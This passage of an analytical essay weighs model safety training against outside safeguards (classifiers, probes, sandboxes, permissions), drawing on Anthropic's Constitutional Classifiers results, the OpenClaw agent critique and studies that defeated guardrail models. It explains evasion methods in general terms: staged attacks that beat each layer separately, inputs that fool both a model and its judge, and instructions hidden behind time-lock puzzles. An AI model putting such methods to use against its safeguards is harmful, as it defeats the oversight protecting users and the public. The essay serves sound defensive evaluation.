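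Most of the other evidence suggests that the problem is broader than RLHF. Qi and colleagues' explanation also covers imitation of human-written answers, and Wolf and colleagues' main theorem applies to any method that leaves some of the bad behaviour in place. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the most reward that training can gain for a given amount of drift from the starting model, and this limit isn't specific to RLHF. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) credits OpenAI's newer approach with more depth, but traces unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model (the model before safety training). OpenAI's improvements also kept reinforcement learning and changed what the models learn from it, which suggests that reinforcement learning isn't the root of the problem.

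Martin's remark that the vulnerability lies deep in the training data, as TechSpective quotes it, is therefore better supported than the April post's emphasis on RLHF. The weakness seems to come from adding safety training to a model that already has dangerous knowledge, although better safety training can make that knowledge much harder for an attacker to extract. Developers could try to filter the knowledge out of the training data, but Sestito doubts that this is feasible. Wei and colleagues suggest building human values into pretraining itself. None of these studies tested attacks on a frontier model trained in either way, so it is still unknown how much of the weakness would remain.

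## How well layers outside the model work

If refusal training leaves gaps, something else has to catch the attacks that get through. In April 2025, HiddenLayer proposed using its own monitoring software, the AISec Platform. Kristin Sestito says the software looks for manipulated inputs and suspicious model behaviour without changing the model.

### From monitoring to permissions

By February 2026 Martin had endorsed a broader remedy, which was to put security controls outside the model. In the OpenClaw post, McCauley and colleagues, including Martin, list "Overreliance on the Model for Security Controls" as the first and perhaps worst of the assistant's faults. OpenClaw let the model decide which files to open and which commands to run, and only a suggestion in the system prompt kept it inside its own workspace. They argue that a model vulnerable to prompt injection can't control access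 once it reads untrusted text.

They recommend running tools in a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can access) and asking the user before a tool runs. They would also replace the general command line with single-purpose tools, stop the agent from rewriting its own instructions, and send all model traffic through one point where a classifier can check for injections. They add that these protections already exist, and that OpenClaw failed because its design made security optional. This position is milder than the April claim that models cannot truly monitor themselves, and more useful to someone building a product.

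HiddenLayer's research team went further in the same direction in *A Security Framework for Coding Agents and their Harnesses* (2026). It includes the heading "Security Must Exist Outside the Model" and calls for minimal permissions, human approval of high-impact actions and independent monitoring of agents as they run.

These recommendations mix two kinds of safeguard. A filter or monitor classifies text and can make mistakes. A permission check applies a fixed rule regardless of the text, so an agent in a sandbox with no network access can't send a stolen file anywhere, even if injected instructions persuade it to try. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* calls the two kinds probabilistic and deterministic, and advises against relying on detection alone. One example it gives is CaMeL, which turns the user's request into restricted code and tracks where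 each piece of data came from, so that text on a web page can't become a command.

Fixed rules make agents less useful, though. An agent that can't send email is safer, but it can't reply to messages. The Forum also warns that users may click through approval requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. This is a weakness in the user approval that McCauley and colleagues recommend.

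Permissions also do little about the problem Martin started with. When a chatbot writes instructions for a weapon, the text itself is the harmful output, and file permissions and network rules don't stop it. An outside layer for a chatbot has to judge text, so its value depends on how often it makes mistakes and whether it makes them on the same inputs as the model.

### What independence is worth

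An "independent" layer can mean one that runs separately from the model, one that is a different kind of system and so fails on different inputs, or one that another company supplies. A vendor's product always comes from another company and usually runs separately, but only testing can show whether it fails on different inputs.

Suppose refusal training misses 5% of harmful attempts and a filter also misses 5%. The share that gets past both is

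P(training misses) × P(filter misses, given that training missed)

If training and the filter each fail on 5% of attempts and their failures are unrelated, 0.25% of attempts (0.05 × 0.05) get past both, a twentieth of the rate with training alone. But an attacker who makes 400 attempts still has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9975^400) of at least one success. If both layers fail on exactly the same inputs, the filter adds no protection, so 5% of attempts succeed and the attacker needs only about 20 for the same chance.

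Real systems fall somewhere in between. The example also shows why a developer would want to notice failed attempts, since someone who can keep trying without penalty will eventually get past even good layers.

### The labs' own layers

The labs call their approach defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one failure doesn't defeat the whole system. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) report in *STACK* that the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include this idea, and that Anthropic and OpenAI used such layers to guard Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to check whether a conversation concerns a topic such as biology, then passes those that do to a classifier that needs more compute.

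Anthropic has published the most detail about these layers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. They use a model without safety training to generate example requests and answers for each kind, then use software to vary the examples through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak styles. They train two classifiers on the results, one that checks the user's input and another that scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

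Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype guarded model. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

The same paper has the comparison that the tests of whole systems by the UK institute and FAR.AI couldn't provide, the same attacks with and without each layer. On a random sample of the participants' prompts, the attack success rates were:

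| Safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

If each added layer only blocked attacks and never let new ones succeed, the input classifier missed about one in seven of the attacks that beat the training and caught the rest.

This is the best evidence for Martin's conclusion, and it comes from a lab. But it probably understates what training contributes. The participants were attacking a model that already had refusal training, so they had little reason to submit the plain requests that training stops easily. Many also reworded the questions so heavily that even the model without safety training rarely gave a harmful answer. The model they attacked dates from June 2024, before several of the improvements in refusal training.

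Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, reports a test of a later version of the classifiers that was practical to run. Of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude's training alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

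Anthropic then gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The defence held for five days, but by the end four participants had got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline. The 339 people who passed at least one question had together spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt. The conditions favoured the attackers because an automatic grader told them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Anthropic says that in normal use it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and fix weaknesses as they appeared. It also recommends using other defences alongside the classifiers.

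### The 2026 successor

Judging questions and answers separately meant an attacker could disguise the content so that neither looked harmful alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that scores the answer together with the question. This worked better but cost 50% more to run, so they looked for savings.

Cunningham and colleagues' final system starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. They paid people to attack each design, and counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

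| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of user traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

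The compute saving is large and hard to dispute. Anthropic estimates that the new design adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic. It also advertises an 87% drop in refusals from the 0.38% rate reported in the 2025 paper. The drop is closer to a third when measured against the older design as rebuilt for the new study.

The gain in security is less certain. At the two-classifier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, so finding only one doesn't show that the final system is stronger. Even at the oldest design's rate, the expected number is under four. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Paid testing measures what bounty hunters can do, and a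 government red team or a well-funded attacker may do better.

A filter can still be useful when an attacker gets past it. Two attacks of the kind that evaded the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other, because the disguises also impaired the model's reasoning. That makes the model much less useful to someone who needs accurate help with a long technical process. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the loss varied between attacks, and that better attacks would probably preserve more of the model's ability.

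Their result on independence is the most useful for Martin's argument. On red-team conversations, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though the probe works from the model's own activity and so is hardly outside it. This suggests that combining different kinds of safeguard matters more than physically separating them from the model. However, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions.

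Anthropic and Martin agree that layers are needed. Anthropic writes that "no AI systems currently on the market have perfectly robust defenses", and Cunningham and colleagues treat the classifiers as the main factor in how well the whole system resists attack. They also suggest training the protected model to resist requests for disguised answers. Anthropic differs from HiddenLayer mainly in treating training as one layer worth improving, while HiddenLayer's staff tend to write about it as the part that failed.

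### When attackers target the layers

Most of these figures come from people attacking one company's classifiers. Three other studies are less encouraging.

In October 2025, McCauley and Schulz showed in *Same Model, Different Hat* that a single input could fool both a model and the jailbreak detector in Guardrails, OpenAI's safety toolkit for developers. Martin was not an author. The detector was a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a judge, so this is close to the worst case in the worked example, where two layers have the same blind spot. The detector blocked an input based on the April 2025 bypass until the researchers adapted the input. OpenAI had already advised in 2023 that language models used as guardrails "have the same vulnerabilities" as the model they guard, as quoted in Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025).

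A month later, Schulz and Yeung (2025) reported in *EchoGram* that certain text could reverse the verdicts of several guardrail models, including an older version of HiddenLayer's own classifier. They attribute this to training data that makers of such classifiers share. The April argument about language models therefore also applies to the proposed remedy, and buying a guardrail model from another company doesn't help if that company trained it on the same public examples.

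In the third study, McKenzie and colleagues guarded an open model, Qwen3-14B, with input and output classifiers that had held an earlier attack to a 0% success rate on clearly dangerous requests. An attack designed to beat the layers in stages succeeded on 71% of those requests. A version prepared without access to the target still succeeded on 33%. The classifiers were small general-purpose models given instructions and examples, and were much weaker than Anthropic's purpose-trained ones. But the researchers let them refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is far stricter than a commercial product could be.

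The staged attack can take far fewer attempts than the multiplication in the worked example implies. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs 1/0.0025, or 400, attempts on average. If the system reveals which layer blocked the request, and a trick for one layer can be combined with a trick for the other, the attacker can solve them one at a time, at about 20 attempts each, or 40 in total. Developers can make this harder by not revealing which layer refused, but a 0% score against old attacks is weak evidence of how the layers would fare against an attacker who has studied them.

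### A theorem about weaker filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask whether a filter could ever be good enough if it uses much less compute than the model it protects. Developers usually choose filters because they need less compute, since a developer who could run an equally powerful and trustworthy system would use that system instead.

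Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. A standard version takes N, the product of two large primes, and asks for

2^(2^t) mod N

Whoever chose the primes for a time-lock puzzle has a shortcut to solving it. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to square a number t times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before. An attacker could hide a harmful instruction behind such a puzzle and encode the puzzle in the choice among many innocent wordings of a prompt. A model that can run t steps recovers the instruction. If t is a million and the filter can run only ten thousand steps, it completes 1% of the work and gets no information about the instruction.

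According to the theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist. A second theorem covers filters on the output, including filters that run for longer than the model, but it matters only where harm is hard to recognise from the text, which isn't true of a plainly written bomb recipe.

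Ball and colleagues show only that such a model exists. They construct one that solves the puzzle and obeys what it finds, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that cryptographers have seen contrived flaws become real ones, such as a weakness in Ethereum contracts that let a thief take more than $60 million in 2016. This is a fair warning against promising that a filter will always work, but it isn't evidence that filters fail against today's attackers. Anthropic's classifiers, which are smaller than the models they guard, stop most attacks.

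The theorem doesn't help HiddenLayer's case much either, because it applies to filters that can query a model but can't look inside it, and most outside vendors have only that kind of access. Ball and colleagues conclude that judgement has to be part of the model itself, which is closer to the labs' hopes for better training than to Martin's remedy. Fixed permissions avoid the problem, because a sandbox can block an action without recognising the instruction that led to it.

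### Who should supply the layer

The sharpest disagreement with the labs is about who provides the safeguards. HiddenLayer says Chris Sestito's podcast interview also covers why guardrails shouldn't come from the company that builds the model. Martin doesn't go that far in any of his quoted statements.

Using an outside supplier has some advantages. A stricter filter raises a lab's computing costs and annoys its customers, which gives the lab a reason to loosen it. A bank that uses models from four companies may also want one policy for all of them, and it knows better than any lab what its agents should be allowed to do. But an outside vendor usually can't read a closed model's internal activity. Access to that activity made Anthropic's system cheaper and supplied the signal that best complemented its others. The Frontier Model Forum divides the work according to what each party controls,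 so developers harden the model and the businesses that deploy it set up sandboxes, permissions and logs. That division seems sensible and leaves plenty of room for vendors.

HiddenLayer stands to gain from the argument, however it is phrased. Its $100 million funding round in September 2026 included M12, Microsoft's venture fund, and the company said its recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year. It also said it helps a leading frontier model provider protect more than 700 million weekly users, so at least one lab seems willing to buy protection from outside. According to Arghire, the money will go towards securing AI coding agents as they run. HiddenLayer had published its framework recommending such protection five weeks earlier.

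HiddenLayer's researchers have also published findings that count against guardrails, which is some evidence of good faith. The Guardrails post is the weaker example, because it exposed a flaw in another company's toolkit, and a security vendor loses nothing by doing that. EchoGram is stronger evidence because it cast doubt on the kind of product HiddenLayer sells and named the company's own classifier, though only an older version. The OpenClaw post is perhaps better evidence still, because developers can follow much of its advice on sandboxes and approval without buying anything.

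Kristin Sestito's post recommends the AISec Platform without giving its detection rate, its false alarm rate or how much computing it uses. Even a recommendation made in good faith doesn't show that the product works. Anthropic has published comparable figures for its own classifiers, along with the jailbreak that got past them.
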